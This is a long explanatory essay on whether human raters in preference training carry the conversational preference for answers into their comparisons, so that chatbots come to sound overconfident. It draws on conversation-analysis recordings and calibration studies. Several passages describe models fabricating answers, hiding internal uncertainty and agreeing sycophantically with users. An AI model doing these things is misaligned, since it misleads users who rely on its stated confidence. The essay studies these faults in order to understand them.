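# Conversational norms against non-answers and overconfidence in preference-trained language models

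## How preference training works and what counts as overconfidence

In everyday conversation, people expect a question to get an answer, and someone who cannot or will not give one usually offers a reason. Conversation analysts, who study recordings of ordinary talk in close detail, have described this pattern for decades. Developers of chatbots such as ChatGPT paid workers to choose between alternative responses, then trained the models on those choices. If the workers brought the expectations of ordinary talk to the job, they may have favoured responses that answered over responses that admitted ignorance, and the training may have made the models sound surer than they should. Judging that idea requires knowing how the training works and what counts as sounding too sure.

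### From a rater's choice to a trained model

Developers first train a large language model on an enormous body of writing to predict which word is likely to come next. The result, called a base model, does not answer questions reliably. In an example from Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the base model Llama 3.1 405B continued the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush's name, then went on to the governor of Florida, internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which was made by training the same base model a good deal further, gave the name and the dates in office, then stopped.

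Some of that further training is imitation, in which people write good responses and the model learns to produce similar ones. Preference training usually comes next and trains the model on people's choices between alternative responses. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Most later work builds on the recipe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which was used to make InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that came shortly before ChatGPT.

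Suppose the prompt is "What year did the town library open?" and the model generates two responses, "It opened in 1911" and "I don't know". A person, called a rater, picks the better one. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors as raters. The raters ranked four to nine responses at a time, which yielded six to 36 pairs per prompt, across about 33,000 prompts.

People can't rate everything a model will write, so the developers next train a second model, called a reward model, on the raters' choices. It is usually a language model altered to output a single number, and training adjusts it until the chosen response in each pair tends to score higher than the rejected one. In a test at OpenAI, reward models correctly predicted about 72% of the choices made by the raters they had learned from, and about 70% of those made by other raters. Two raters agreed with each other about 73% of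 the time.

In the last step, the language model generates responses to a further set of prompts, the reward model scores each response, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. A penalty keeps the language model from drifting too far from where it started. Raters take no part in this step; the 31,000 prompts OpenAI used for it had no human labels. If the reward model tends to give "I don't know" a low score, that tendency now affects training on questions that no rater saw. Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut, drops the reward model and trains the language model directly on the preference pairs. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) extends nearly all of its analysis of human judgements in RLHF to this method.

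Preference training is no longer the only training that shapes how a chatbot converses. Lambert describes leading models as going through many rounds of training, some of which use rewards from automatic checks of mathematics or code. Language models also now make many of the preference comparisons, because a human comparison costs a dollar or more and a model's costs less than a cent. Developers still use human comparisons, but the proportions of human and model comparisons used for the newest models are not public. It is therefore uncertain how far findings about human raters apply to today's models, though a model that makes comparisons may itself have learned from human choices.

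### What the rater sees

Raters usually have little context. Developers normally ask them to choose between responses to the last message in a conversation, and someone else often wrote that message. OpenAI's raters judged responses to prompts that customers had submitted. They could not see why a customer wanted a response, so they inferred the intent from the wording and skipped prompts where the task was very unclear. Most comparisons had a single rater. But in an early Anthropic interface, the rater held the conversation with the model and then chose between two replies, and some chat products ask their own users to choose.

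The rater usually has no answer key either. Lambert points out that the chosen response is often not correct, only better than the alternatives, which may all be wrong. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a report on assembling a very large set of comparisons, describes pairs that people without expertise in the field could not easily judge. A rater choosing between "1911" and "1921" can't look up the date because the question doesn't name the town, so the rater can only judge how the responses read.

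Factual questions were also a fairly small part of the work. Open questions made up 12.4% of the prompts for which OpenAI's raters compared answers, and questions about a supplied text made up another 2.6%, while requests to write something made up 45.6%. Raters who also judge stories and slogans may well apply the same standards to questions with a right answer.

### Six replies to one question

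The library question allows at least six kinds of reply.

| Kind of reply | Example |
|---|---|
| Plain statement | "It opened in 1911." |
| Strengthened answer | "I'm certain it opened in 1911." |
| Hedged answer | "I think it opened in 1911, but I'm not sure." |
| "I don't know" with a reason | "I don't know. I have no information about that library." |
| Question back | "Which town?" |
| Refusal | "I can't help with that question." |

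*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes strengtheners, plain statements and hedges, using the capital of Mauritania as an example. A strengthener is wording that marks certainty. A hedge, which the paper calls a "weakener", weakens the claim. A plain statement contains neither.

The bottom three are non-answers, which respond to the question without answering it. Stivers and Robinson, in *A preference for progressivity in interaction* (2006), distinguish answers from non-answers in human conversation. By their distinction, a hedged reply such as "I think it opened in 1911" is still an answer. A dislike of non-answers would not by itself count against it, so anyone who wants to explain missing hedges by such a dislike has to justify extending it to hedged answers.

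The non-answers also differ from one another. "I don't know" is an abstention, in which the speaker declines to answer because they lack the knowledge. The sentence after it is an account, the conversation analyst's term for the reason a speaker gives for not answering. A refusal may have nothing to do with knowledge. "Which town?" is arguably the best of the six replies, since the question as it stands has no single answer. If the user had named the town two messages earlier, it would be among the worst, but a rater who saw only the last exchange would not know that the user had done so.

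### Calibration and overconfidence

Calibration is how closely the confidence expressed in a model's answers, whether implied or stated, matches how often those answers are right. Suppose a model gives an opening year for each of 100 town libraries, labels every answer "90% sure", and gets 60 right. It is overconfident by 30 percentage points. A second model also gets 60 right but labels every answer "60% sure". It is perfectly calibrated but no more accurate than the first. A third labels 50 answers "90% sure" and gets 45 of them right, then labels the other 50 "30% sure" and gets 15 right. It also gets 60 right in total and is perfectly calibrated, but the user can tell from its labels which answers to check.

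Base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, according to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), but both RLHF and instruction tuning, which is the imitation stage, make their calibration worse even where accuracy improves. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) also attributes the damage to the two stages together. These findings don't yet show that raters' preferences are the cause, because a finished chatbot has gone through imitation, preference training and often other steps. The chat format seems to contribute too. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* cites a finding that instruction-tuned models show more confidence in an answer when it appears as their own output than when the user supplies the same answer.

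Researchers can measure a model's confidence from the probabilities it assigns to possible answers, or they can ask it for a number. Most users see only words, which have no fixed percentage attached, so researchers also need to test how confident those words sound to people. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people the opening words of replies to hard trivia questions, such as "I think it's", and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. Nearly 90% said they would rely on it after either an expression of certainty or a plain statement, while about 90% preferred to look it up after a hedge.

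The sample was small and the participants were playing a game, but the gap between hedges and everything else is very wide. A bare "It opened in 1911" therefore counts as a confident answer, and a model can be overconfident without using the word "certain". Models are also often wrong when they do use strengtheners. In 2023, Zhou and colleagues gave nine models four-option questions, with prompts that mostly asked for some sign of certainty, and only 53% of the answers with strengtheners were correct.

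Preference-trained models can also be underconfident. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT produced a paragraph on why nobody could accurately predict the result. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that their raters favoured hedged responses because they had been told to reward epistemic humility. A theory about raters therefore has to allow for cases where preference training does not push models towards certainty.

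### Suppressed uncertainty, fabrication and sycophancy

People complain of overconfidence in chatbots when they mean any of several things, and the causes need not be the same.

Uncertainty is suppressed when something inside the model indicates that the answer may be wrong but the reply gives no hint of it. For example, the model's probabilities might put 1911 at 40% and 1921 at 30%, while the reply is simply "It opened in 1911," which may still be correct. The term "suppressed" doesn't imply any intention to hide the uncertainty. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) offers evidence that models contain such information. The researchers used the activity inside several models to extract a well-calibrated estimate of whether an answer was right. The models' stated confidence varied along a nearly unrelated internal direction. The cosine similarity between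 the two directions was below 0.04, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 no overlap. When the researchers steered the stated confidence to match the internal estimate, calibration improved substantially.

Fabrication means giving an invented answer as if it were known. The model may not be suppressing anything when it does this. Perhaps no text in the training data mentioned the library, and the model generates a year because a year normally follows such a question. A hedged answer can still be fabricated. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT first said there was no clear answer, then reported what "some experts believe" about the benefits.

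Sycophancy is agreement with what a user says or implies when it is wrong. For example, if a library opened in 1911 and the user writes "It was 1921, wasn't it?", a sycophantic model agrees, even though it would otherwise have given the right year. Lambert, inspired by John Schulman, one of the InstructGPT researchers, asks whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the responses, since that person may reward agreement.

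If raters dislike non-answers, that would help explain fabrication most directly, because inventing a year is the obvious alternative to saying "I don't know". It would explain missing hedges less directly, and sycophancy least directly, because a model that corrects a user by saying "No, it was 1911" is still giving an answer.

### Two meanings of "preference"

The word "preference" can confuse readers here because it is a technical term with different meanings in machine learning and conversation analysis. In machine learning, it refers to what a rater chose. *Preference Organization* (2010), a summary of one part of a collection of studies, describes preference in conversation analysis as an "institutionalized ranking of alternatives" and expressly excludes personal desires. The ranking shows in how people time and word their replies. They tend to give preferred replies promptly and simply,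 but delay dispreferred ones and add qualifications and reasons. Someone who longs to avoid a dinner will still usually hesitate and explain when declining the invitation. Pillet-Shore's *Preference* (2023) reports that most conversation analysts use the term in this public sense, though a minority connect it with the expression of what individuals personally want.

A *conversational preference* is such a ranking of possible replies. A *rater preference* is what a rater chooses in a comparison. Neither has to express a heartfelt wish. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that raters often respond without holding any real opinion, or construct one on the spot from cues in the task. Removing the most inconsistent raters from the analysis changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts.

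Using the word "preference" for both conversational preferences and raters' choices would make the link between them look true by definition, which it is not. Conversational preferences arise among people who take turns in real time and have each other's feelings to consider. A rater reads finished text, often a reply to a stranger's question, with no awkward pause to notice and nobody to offend. Do raters still carry the conversational preference for answers into their comparisons, and so choose answers over honest non-answers? If they do, does training on those choices make language models sound surer than their accuracy warrants?

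## What conversation analysts found about answers and non-answers

Conversation analysts study recordings of dinner conversations, phone calls and doctors' appointments, using transcripts that include breaths, overlaps and silences of a few tenths of a second. They mostly look at what each person did next rather than asking the speakers what they meant. A reply gives evidence of how someone understood the previous remark, and the other person can object if they misunderstood it. So when analysts claim that people prefer answers to non-answers, they mean a pattern that other researchers can look for in the same recordings.

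### What a question makes due

Much of conversation comes in pairs, such as a greeting and a return greeting or a question and an answer, which analysts call adjacency pairs. Once someone has produced the first half, the second is due, and people act as though it is missing until it comes. In a phone call that Stivers and Robinson transcribe, a grandmother who fears that her granddaughter is destroying herself asks, "Now will you do that for me?" and gets two and a half seconds of silence. She says "Honey" and asks again. After another silence the granddaughter says "Well", pauses for two more seconds and objects that talking to a doctor would be expensive.

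A non-answer can also fill the gap after a question. Someone who asks whether dinner is ready and hears "I don't know" can't complain of being ignored, but they presumably asked to decide what to do next, and the reply doesn't help them decide. "I don't know" completes the pair without moving the activity forward as an answer would, and a question back delays completing the pair. Conversation analysts call people's tendency to keep things moving "progressivity," and Stivers and Robinson use it to explain why answers should rank above non-answers.

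They credit Steven Clayman with that ranking, but say he offered little evidence for it beyond the fact that people have to account for not answering. To get more evidence, they collected about 260 questions from video recordings of American English speakers in conversations of three or more people, some with family or friends and some with doctors. They included only questions that sought information and left out requests for action, where the ranking of replies is more complicated.

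### Evidence that answers rank higher

The person addressed answered about 85% of the questions. In about 12% of cases they replied with something else, most often a version of "I don't know", and in the remaining 3% someone else replied or nobody did. The description of non-answers is therefore based on only about 31 replies to the 260 questions, although Stivers and Robinson add examples from older studies.

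The frequency of answers is weak evidence of a ranking anyway, because people tend to ask someone who knows. *An overview of the question–response system in American English conversation* (Stivers, 2010) examined 328 questions from 17 conversations in Southern California. Overall, 76% of the questions got an answer, 19% got a non-answer and 5% got no response. Yes/no questions got answers 80% of the time, but questions with a word such as "what" or "when", like the one about the library's opening year, got them only 68% of the time. In the conversations with more than two people, 85% of the questions concerned something on which the addressee was the authority, such as their own wishes. Most people can answer a question like that, so we can't infer much from the high rate of answers about how they feel obliged to reply when they can't.

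The way people word non-answers is better evidence that they rank below answers. At another dinner, Shane points at Michael's plate and asks, "Are those peas any good?" Michael is silent for 0.7 seconds, then says that he doesn't know and that he hasn't looked at them. "I don't know" already explains why he can't answer, and he goes on to explain why he doesn't know. When a boy in another family asks what kind of fish they are eating, his mother says only "Halibut". If non-answers ranked equally with answers, Michael would have no more need to explain himself than she does. Non-answers in the collection often start late and open with "uh" or "well", and many include an explanation like his.

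Silence after a question is weaker evidence for the same point. Talking with his housemate Gio about Gio's lunch, Lance asks "MSG?", which leans towards a yes. When Gio doesn't reply at once, Lance tries "No MSG?", which a "no" would agree with. In fact Gio isn't sure whether the food had MSG in it. Lance had treated a very short silence as the start of an unwelcome answer, and Stivers and Robinson report that questioners typically do this instead of concluding that no answer is coming. But Lance may just have judged an unwelcome answer more likely than no answer, since he had good reason to think Gio knew what was in his own lunch.

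People also go to some trouble to answer. In one exchange, Judy asks Gio whether the French fries are done while he is across the kitchen and can't see them. He could truthfully say "I don't know," but he walks to the stove and, two seconds after the question, says "Oh yeah."

### Hedging in place of "I don't know"

Gio could go and look, but speakers who can't do that often hedge. In a phone call that Anita Pomerantz analysed in 1984, one speaker asks, "How is Aunt Kallie?" The other replies, "Well, I suspect she's better," and explains that Aunt Kallie was better the last time they talked to Mother. She then turns away from the phone to ask someone named Allen, and reports that Allen doesn't know anything new "either". By saying "either", she reveals that she doesn't know, though she never says so outright.

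In a similar case from Pomerantz, someone asks about the condition of a building. The other speaker says that he hasn't inspected it, which would be enough to account for not answering, but he adds that he has driven past a few times and it "doesn't appear to be too bad".

Speakers sometimes imply a hedge instead of stating it. *Universal Properties of Interaction*, a book chapter on what conversation has in common across languages, gives the example of asking a colleague "Where's Dan?" and hearing that he was in the street ten minutes ago. The listener can infer that the colleague doesn't know exactly where Dan is now, because otherwise she would have said where he is. The inference relies on what the philosopher Paul Grice called the cooperative principle, by which speakers normally say what is true and relevant and give as much information as the other person needs.

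These speakers answer without claiming knowledge they don't have. This suggests that a preference for answers should produce more hedging, since a hedged answer lets the speaker avoid saying "I don't know". Bluffing would also let the speaker avoid saying it, but would breach Grice's requirement of truth. We can't tell from the recordings how often people bluff, because Stivers and Robinson were studying the form of replies and did not set out to check whether the answers were right.

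Some evidence suggests that hedged answers rank below definite ones. In a sorority house, Darci looks at Brenda and asks whether the fax machine has to be on. After a second, Brenda says "I think" and breaks off. A fifth of a second later, Cammie says, "Yeah it does have to be on." Stivers and Robinson take this as a sign that bystanders may step in when a reply is "not definitive as an answer", as well as when it is not an answer. But Brenda was slow as well as unsure, and she never finished her sentence, so Cammie might not have stepped in if Brenda had promptly said "I think it does".

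Researchers also differ over when a hedged reply counts as a non-answer. To keep borderline cases out of the category of answers, Stivers counted "maybe" and "probably" as non-answers, alongside "I don't know", "I can't remember" and indirect replies. When a visitor asked Roy whether he had seen the basketball player Dennis Rodman, who used to live nearby, Roy said, "He sold his place." This counted as a non-answer, although it told the visitor more than a "no" would have. Stivers says the 19% figure may be slightly too high for this reason.

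### Answers from someone else

A speaker usually directs a question to one person, by name, by gaze or by asking something only that person could know, and the others normally let that person answer. When Judy asked Gio about the fries, their housemate Robert also went to the stove. Robert was the household's cooking expert and stood slightly closer, but he left the answer to Gio. Stivers and Robinson describe this as a second preference, for a reply from the person addressed. They then looked for cases where the two preferences conflict to see which is stronger.

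In one such case, a paediatrician asks a six-year-old girl what's up. Her mother evidently knows, but stays quiet for more than a second while the girl thinks. When the girl says, "I don't know," her mother immediately starts to describe the symptoms. The girl had taken her turn, and her mother could politely have left the matter there, but she answered because the doctor still had no answer.

Bystanders also step in after a silence. A mother asks "What're you doing Dad?" while her husband is bent over the answering machine. He doesn't reply, and after 0.7 seconds their son says, "He's listening." The boy's answer gives his mother the information she wanted and lets his father go on listening. In cases like this, bystanders put the questioner's claim to an answer ahead of the addressed person's claim to the turn.

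Stivers and Robinson conclude from such cases that an answer from someone who wasn't asked ranks above a non-answer from the person who was. The cases are rare. In the later Californian collection, the person addressed was the one who replied 94% of the time, and Stivers and Robinson had to search further recordings for more examples of bystanders stepping in. They also doubt that the ranking holds everywhere, and suggest that in a strongly stratified society, answering for somebody of higher rank might seem disrespectful even after that person had said "I don't know".

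### The separate preference for agreement

Harvey Sacks, one of the founders of conversation analysis, and Pomerantz described a different preference, about which answer is given. The wording of many yes/no questions favours one answer. "You're coming, aren't you?" favours yes, and "You're not coming, are you?" favours no. The favoured answer is the preferred reply, and the other tends to come with the usual delays and reasons. In the collection Stivers studied, 72% of the yes/no questions that were answered got a confirmation and 28% a disconfirmation.

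A plain "no" to "You're coming, aren't you?" goes against the preference for agreement but fully satisfies the preference for an answer. Stivers and Robinson argue that such a "no" still ranks above a non-answer. Part of their evidence is the MSG exchange, in which Lance reworded his question to make "no" easier to say and so improve his chance of getting an answer. In another exchange, Don looks at Jan and asks whether Allentown is "the biblical one". Jan is silent for half a second, and Barbara says "No" and laughs. Nobody had asked Barbara, so she had no obligation to speak, yet she gave an answer that went against the question's slant.

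Later work has made the preference for agreement look weaker, at least for some questions. Robinson (2020), in *Revisiting Preference Organization in Context*, examined 249 positively worded yes/no questions from people who were seeking information and did not seem to know the answer, as when a stranger asks "Do you have any pets?" He compared how long people took to answer, whether their eyes shifted and what they did just before they spoke. By these measures, a flat "no" may be no less preferred than a flat "yes". Conditional replies, which make the answer depend on something, were the ones that looked dispreferred. American telephone calls show a similar pattern. People word a "yes" and a "no" fairly similarly whichever answer the question favors, while replies that commit to neither are much more roundabout.

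Robinson's result casts some doubt on the idea that hedged answers are safe because they count as answers. If the library has moved, "It depends which building you mean" is a helpful reply to the library question, but people seem to treat replies of this kind as second best. Such a reply isn't quite a hedge, though, because a speaker who says "it depends" may be sure of the facts and object only to the way the question divides them up.

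Of the two preferences, the one for agreement is the closer match to sycophancy in a chatbot.

### Non-answers that do different jobs

A person who is asked a question can often ask one back without causing trouble. Kristina asks her housemate Tara whether she cried to her ex-boyfriend on the phone. Tara says "What?", Kristina repeats the question, and Tara says, "Not on purpose." Stivers and Robinson observe that people easily understand a reply like "What?" as a step towards answering. It briefly delays the answer so that both speakers can be sure they mean the same thing. Of the questions that Stivers counted, 31% were of this type, attempts to sort out a problem with something another person had just said.

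"I don't know" is harder to interpret because people use it for several purposes. John Heritage treated it in 1984 as a claim that the speaker is unable to answer, which is a good excuse because nobody can fairly blame a person for not giving information they don't have. But people who do know the answer can use the same excuse. Beach and Metzger (1997), in *Claiming insufficient knowledge*, found speakers using the phrase to mark real uncertainty, to stay neutral and end an awkward topic, and to put off accepting an invitation or a request.

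An exchange about an umbrella shows why a listener might doubt an "I don't know". Sonny has come in wet, and Mike asks why he didn't take the umbrella. Sonny says he doesn't know. This is hard to believe, since the question is about something he had just done, and "Why didn't you take it?" can easily sound like a criticism. Rick then explains that it wasn't raining when Sonny left, and after that Sonny has plenty to say about how hard it was raining. He probably said "I don't know" more because he was being told off than because he didn't know.

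So people may have two reasons to dislike "I don't know". It doesn't move the conversation forward, and it may be a polite refusal to cooperate. The second reason matters much less when the listener has no cause to think the speaker is hiding anything. An account such as Michael's, that he hasn't looked at the peas, helps by making the ignorance believable.

Nguyen and Fox Tree, in *Pragmatic uses of I don't know, boosters, and hedges in text and talk*, compared "I don't know" with phrases such as "totally" and "kinda" in face-to-face conversation, instant messaging and audiovisual talk. The uses varied with the medium, the purpose of the conversation and whether the people were friends or strangers, so findings about family dinners may not apply to written exchanges.

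### What response times add

If people treat non-answers as second best, they should tend to delay them. Stivers, Enfield and colleagues (2009), in *Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation*, timed replies in ten languages, from major world languages to those of small indigenous communities. The average gap before a reply to a yes/no question was 208 milliseconds, according to the summary in *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations*. Japanese speakers were fastest, averaging 7 milliseconds, and Danish speakers slowest, averaging 469. The same factors helped explain the speed of replies in every language, including whether the reply was an answer. In English, answers came significantly faster than non-answers, and confirmations faster than disconfirmations.

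These measurements extend the finding beyond Californian housemates, but they don't show that the cause is social. A gap of 200 milliseconds is much too short to plan a reply. *Universal Properties of Interaction* puts the minimum for naming a picture at about 600 milliseconds and the time for a short sentence at about 1,500, so people must begin planning while the other person is still talking. Someone who knows the answer can have it ready by the end of the question, but someone who doesn't has to search their memory and give up, which would take longer even if they felt no reluctance. The excuses people attach to non-answers, such as not having looked at the peas, are better evidence of a norm, because a failed search doesn't require an excuse.

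The length of silence that counts as a delay also varies between languages. *Expanded transition spaces*, a study of speakers of Garrwa, an Aboriginal language of northern Australia, reports an average gap of 0.75 seconds across 62 pairs of questions and answers. That is about 50% longer than the longest average among the ten languages, though the study warns against a direct comparison because the methods differed. Still, a 0.7-second silence like Michael's in the peas example would have been unremarkable in Garrwa.

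### Where people accept "I don't know", and where it costs more

Settings other than ordinary conversation have their own rules. A witness in court who doesn't know the answer is supposed to say "I don't know" rather than guess. But a witness can also use the phrase to avoid helping the other side, and a lawyer may try to make it look evasive. Beach and Metzger found that speakers under cross-examination adapt the everyday uses of "I don't know". In a broadcast interview, a politician who doesn't answer can expect the interviewer to repeat the question, and the failure to answer may become news.

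Saying "don't know" is much easier in a survey than in conversation. Many surveys offer it as a choice, so respondents can tick it without delay or excuse, and the answer can be informative. *"We Don't Know" Means "They're Not Sure"* (2021) analysed 161 questions from 11 surveys conducted from 1993 to 2019. The share of people who said "don't know" explained about half the variation in the average confidence of those who gave an answer. *Dismissing "Don't Know" Responses to Perceived Risk Survey Items* draws on a decade of work on health risks and concludes that people who say they don't know their risk probably don't. Neither study compares surveys with conversation, but both suggest that people admit ignorance quite readily when a survey offers the option and nobody is waiting for them to speak.

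Experts are in the opposite position, since people who consult them expect them to know. *I Don't Know* presents a mathematical model in which experts advise politicians and care about their reputation for competence. These experts may avoid admitting ignorance even when someone can later check whether their predictions came true. In the model, checking something that only a good expert would notice, such as whether anyone could know the policy's effect at all, gives an uninformed expert a reason to say "I don't know". Stivers and Robinson suggest in a footnote that how hard people try to answer in conversation may depend partly on whether others hold them responsible for knowing.

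### Non-answers from a machine

In *Progressivity for Voice Interface Design*, Fischer, Reeves and colleagues (2019) applied the same ideas to people talking to a machine. They used recordings of five households that each had an Amazon Echo, a speaker with a voice assistant called Alexa, for a month. The six hours of recordings contained 883 requests to the assistant, of which only a minority went smoothly. In one that did, a man named Rob asked for a radio station, the station came on, and he said nothing further. The researchers treat his silence as a sign that he had got what he wanted.

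In a less successful exchange, Susan asked Alexa at a family dinner to "set us a family quiz". The device replied that it couldn't find the answer to the question it had heard. Her daughter Emma, aged 11, tried again in nearly the same words, and the device replied that it didn't have the answer to that question. Liam, aged 10, added "please", which made the others laugh. When he got a third non-answer, he imitated the device by saying "beep". Their father then raised his voice and shortened the request to "family quiz". The family acted as though the device had misheard them, not as though it lacked an answer, and kept changing the request.

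A non-answer was less of an obstacle when it gave some idea of what had gone wrong. When Rob asked for white noise, he drew out the word "start", and the device said it was having trouble understanding. He repeated the request with a shorter "start", and the noise began. Fischer and colleagues compare this to the accounts that people give one another, though they say the device is not a partner in conversation. A clarifying question also helped in a limited way. Emma asked for a quiz called "Beat the Intro", and the device asked whether she wanted a station for "b b intro". She said "no" before it had finished. She didn't get her quiz, but she could tell at once how the device had interpreted her request.

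The researchers advise designers to keep replies short, avoid repeating near-identical non-answers, and consider telling users what the device heard. They base this on a handful of transcribed exchanges and call the findings preliminary. The people in those exchanges were also more often giving commands than seeking facts, whereas Stivers and Robinson studied questions that sought information. That difference affects what counts as progress in a conversation. Rob could hear for himself that he had the right radio station. If he had asked what year the town library opened, a wrong answer would have sounded as good as the right one and given him no more reason to ask again.

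## The case that raters apply conversational norms

A rater comparing two chatbot responses to the library question is often as badly placed as Rob would have been. If accuracy can't decide the comparison, something else has to. On the conversational account, it is the habit of expecting a question to get an answer. The argument has four premises:

1. A chatbot's response looks like a turn in talk. It comes straight after a question, in ordinary sentences, and addresses the person who asked.
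2. Raters judge it with the habits they use in talk, at least when they can't check the facts.
3. Those habits rank answers above non-answers, including honest non-answers.
4. Preference training copies the ranking into the model, which then answers in cases where it should have admitted ignorance.

A slight preference for answers could be enough to teach a model to avoid saying "I don't know" if the preference is consistent across most comparisons, because a reward model learns from tendencies across thousands of pairs. Raters need not disapprove of "I don't know" or believe that a machine has manners. They also don't have to choose answers they know to be wrong, because the preference matters when they are choosing between "1911" and "I don't know" and have no idea whether 1911 is right.

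The recordings of ordinary talk support the ranking of answers above non-answers. The evidence that raters apply that ranking is much less direct. Ghafouri and colleagues note that survey respondents without an opinion often give one anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. They add that raters must choose between routine factual responses even though these give them little to have a preference about. A rater who doesn't know whether the correct date is 1911 or 1921 can still see whether a response answers the question.

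A rater could make the same choice without applying conversational norms. Rating instructions often use the word "helpful", which may mean informative to one rater and emotionally supportive to another. A rater who takes it to mean informative will mark down "I don't know" because it contains no information, whether or not it breaks a conversational norm. Broader evidence that raters reward good conversation has the same weakness. In *Amulet*, Ramnath, Mudgil and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o label responses and found that chosen ones usually followed more conversational principles than rejected ones. But those principles included truth and relevance, which almost anyone would reward.

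### DeVilling's "polite liar"

DeVilling (2025) states the idea most fully in *The Polite Liar*, arguing that preference data reflect "conversational norms, not epistemic norms". Epistemic norms concern what a speaker has good enough evidence to say. In DeVilling's view, raters reward responses that are fluent, complete and courteous, and penalise those that refuse, hedge or admit ignorance, so a model trained on their choices learns to sound as though it knows. DeVilling borrows the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of "bullshit", meaning speech produced without concern for its truth. On this view the model isn't lying, since a liar has to keep track of the truth to hide it.

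DeVilling describes the paper as conceptual and its examples as illustrative, and reports no new measurements. To support the claim that raters consistently prefer assertive text to hedged text, DeVilling cites a study in which people compared summaries. Summaries aren't replies to questions, so the study provides little evidence about how raters treat "I don't know". DeVilling also cites a comparison of chatbot and physician replies to patients' questions, in which evaluators rated the chatbot higher for quality and empathy. DeVilling takes this as a sign that presentation drove the ratings, but the chatbot's replies may also have been accurate, which nobody independently checked.

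The four premises above are narrower than DeVilling's argument, which draws on philosophers of language rather than recorded conversations. DeVilling's conversational norms include politeness, fluency and a preference for long responses, so almost any fault in a chatbot could count as evidence for them. A norm that ranks answers above non-answers is easier to test, because it implies that raters will penalise some uncertain replies more than others.

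### Why a comparison may be harsher than a conversation

In conversation, somebody else can answer after a non-answer, as the mother did for her daughter at the paediatrician's. Nobody can do this when a rater compares two responses, so the rater sees "I don't know" as all the user will get, and sees it beside a response that gives a year. People in conversation seldom face such a direct contrast. Michael's remark that he hadn't looked at the peas might have sounded feebler beside another reply saying they were delicious.

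Showing raters more responses at once might help the honest reply. OpenAI's raters ranked several at a time. If three responses gave three different opening years, an attentive rater could infer that the model was guessing and rank "I don't know" first. A rater who sees only "1911" and "I don't know" doesn't have that evidence.

The value of a clarifying question depends especially on how the conversation continues. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, discuss a question about "football", which could mean either of two sports. GPT-4 and Gemini each assumed one meaning and answered. The researchers speculate that rating practice is partly responsible, because raters who see only the next response can't tell how useful a clarifying question would turn out to be and may prefer a complete answer that presumes too much.

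Zhang and colleagues' remedy was to extend the comparison by one exchange. A simulated user replied to the clarifying question, the model answered, and the preference depended on whether that answer was the one the user wanted. If asking and answering directly did equally well, the direct answer was preferred, so that the model would not learn to ask needlessly. The three models trained this way scored 4–5% higher than models trained on ordinary single-response preferences on F1, which here measures how well a model's answers matched those that different users expected. The experiment shows that preferences collected one exchange later can teach a model something different, but because the users were simulated, it doesn't show that human raters undervalue questions. Clarification is often needed. In a widely used set of questions that people had typed into Google, annotators judged about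 56% to be ambiguous.

A wrong guess is also more likely to be caught in conversation than in a comparison of responses. If Gio had called the French fries done without looking, Judy would have found out when she bit into one and could have complained. In an example from DeVilling, a commercial model without access to the current time said it was 3:47 PM in Tokyo. When the user asked whether it was sure, the model apologised and admitted that it couldn't know. A rater who judged only the first response would have seen a prompt, precise answer but not the admission.

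Ordinary users don't always catch wrong guesses either. In an experiment in *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (2022), people solved crosswords with help from one of several language models. They rated TextDavinci as significantly more helpful than the others, yet it significantly improved the accuracy of their letters on only one of five puzzles. On another puzzle, people did worse with it. The researchers suggest that users may have mistaken confident, fluent misinformation for help. These users could check answers against the grid, where wrong letters would clash, but most raters have no such check.

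Raters don't need the answer themselves, which gives them one reason to be more lenient about non-answers than people in conversation. Whether raters comparing responses are harsher overall therefore depends on how much of the dislike of non-answers comes from needing the answer, and how much from a general sense that questions should be answered.

### What the account predicts

Raters who mark down "I don't know" may simply like confidence, rather than be applying conversational norms. The two explanations imply different treatment of several of the six library replies.

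Strengtheners offer the clearest test. Raters who like confidence should choose "I'm certain it opened in 1911" over "It opened in 1911", but raters who want the question answered have no reason to, since both statements answer it. The strengthener might even count slightly against the response, because people don't usually vouch for something nobody has doubted.

Hedges are harder for the conversational account to explain. A hedged reply is still an answer, and the speakers in the recordings used hedges to avoid saying "I don't know". But the person who was told "I suspect she's better" about Aunt Kallie had no firmer version to compare it with, while a rater often has one. If definite answers rank above hedged ones in conversation, as the exchange about the fax machine weakly suggests, raters should prefer a plain statement to a hedged answer, and a hedged answer to any non-answer. A liking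 for confidence would also lead raters to penalize hedges, so that penalty is little evidence for the conversational account unless we also know whether strengtheners raise ratings.

The conversational account implies that giving a reason should soften the penalty for not answering. "I don't know. I have no information about that library" should lose less often than a bare "I don't know", provided the test controls for any preference raters have for longer responses. If raters want confidence, the second sentence shouldn't help, because it only dwells on the model's ignorance. A reply that tells the user where to look, such as "I don't know, but the town council should have a record", should lose less often than either reply without the suggestion, by analogy with a conversation that Stivers and Robinson transcribe. Ana asks Darci for the fax number of the house, Darci hesitates, and Brenda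 says it is on the fax machine upstairs. Stivers and Robinson don't count this as an answer, but they say it serves the purpose of one, because Ana now knows where to find the number.

If raters apply conversational norms, clarifying questions should lose to answers even when the questions are necessary. People tolerate "What?" in conversation because they expect an answer to follow, but in a single-response comparison it never does. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) also blame training built around single exchanges for how rarely models ask questions, and they found fewer questions in the preferred responses of one synthetic dataset than in the rejected ones. The penalty should shrink when raters can see the next exchange. Neither prediction clearly follows from a preference for confidence, since "Which town?" makes no claim that could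 sound confident or unconfident.

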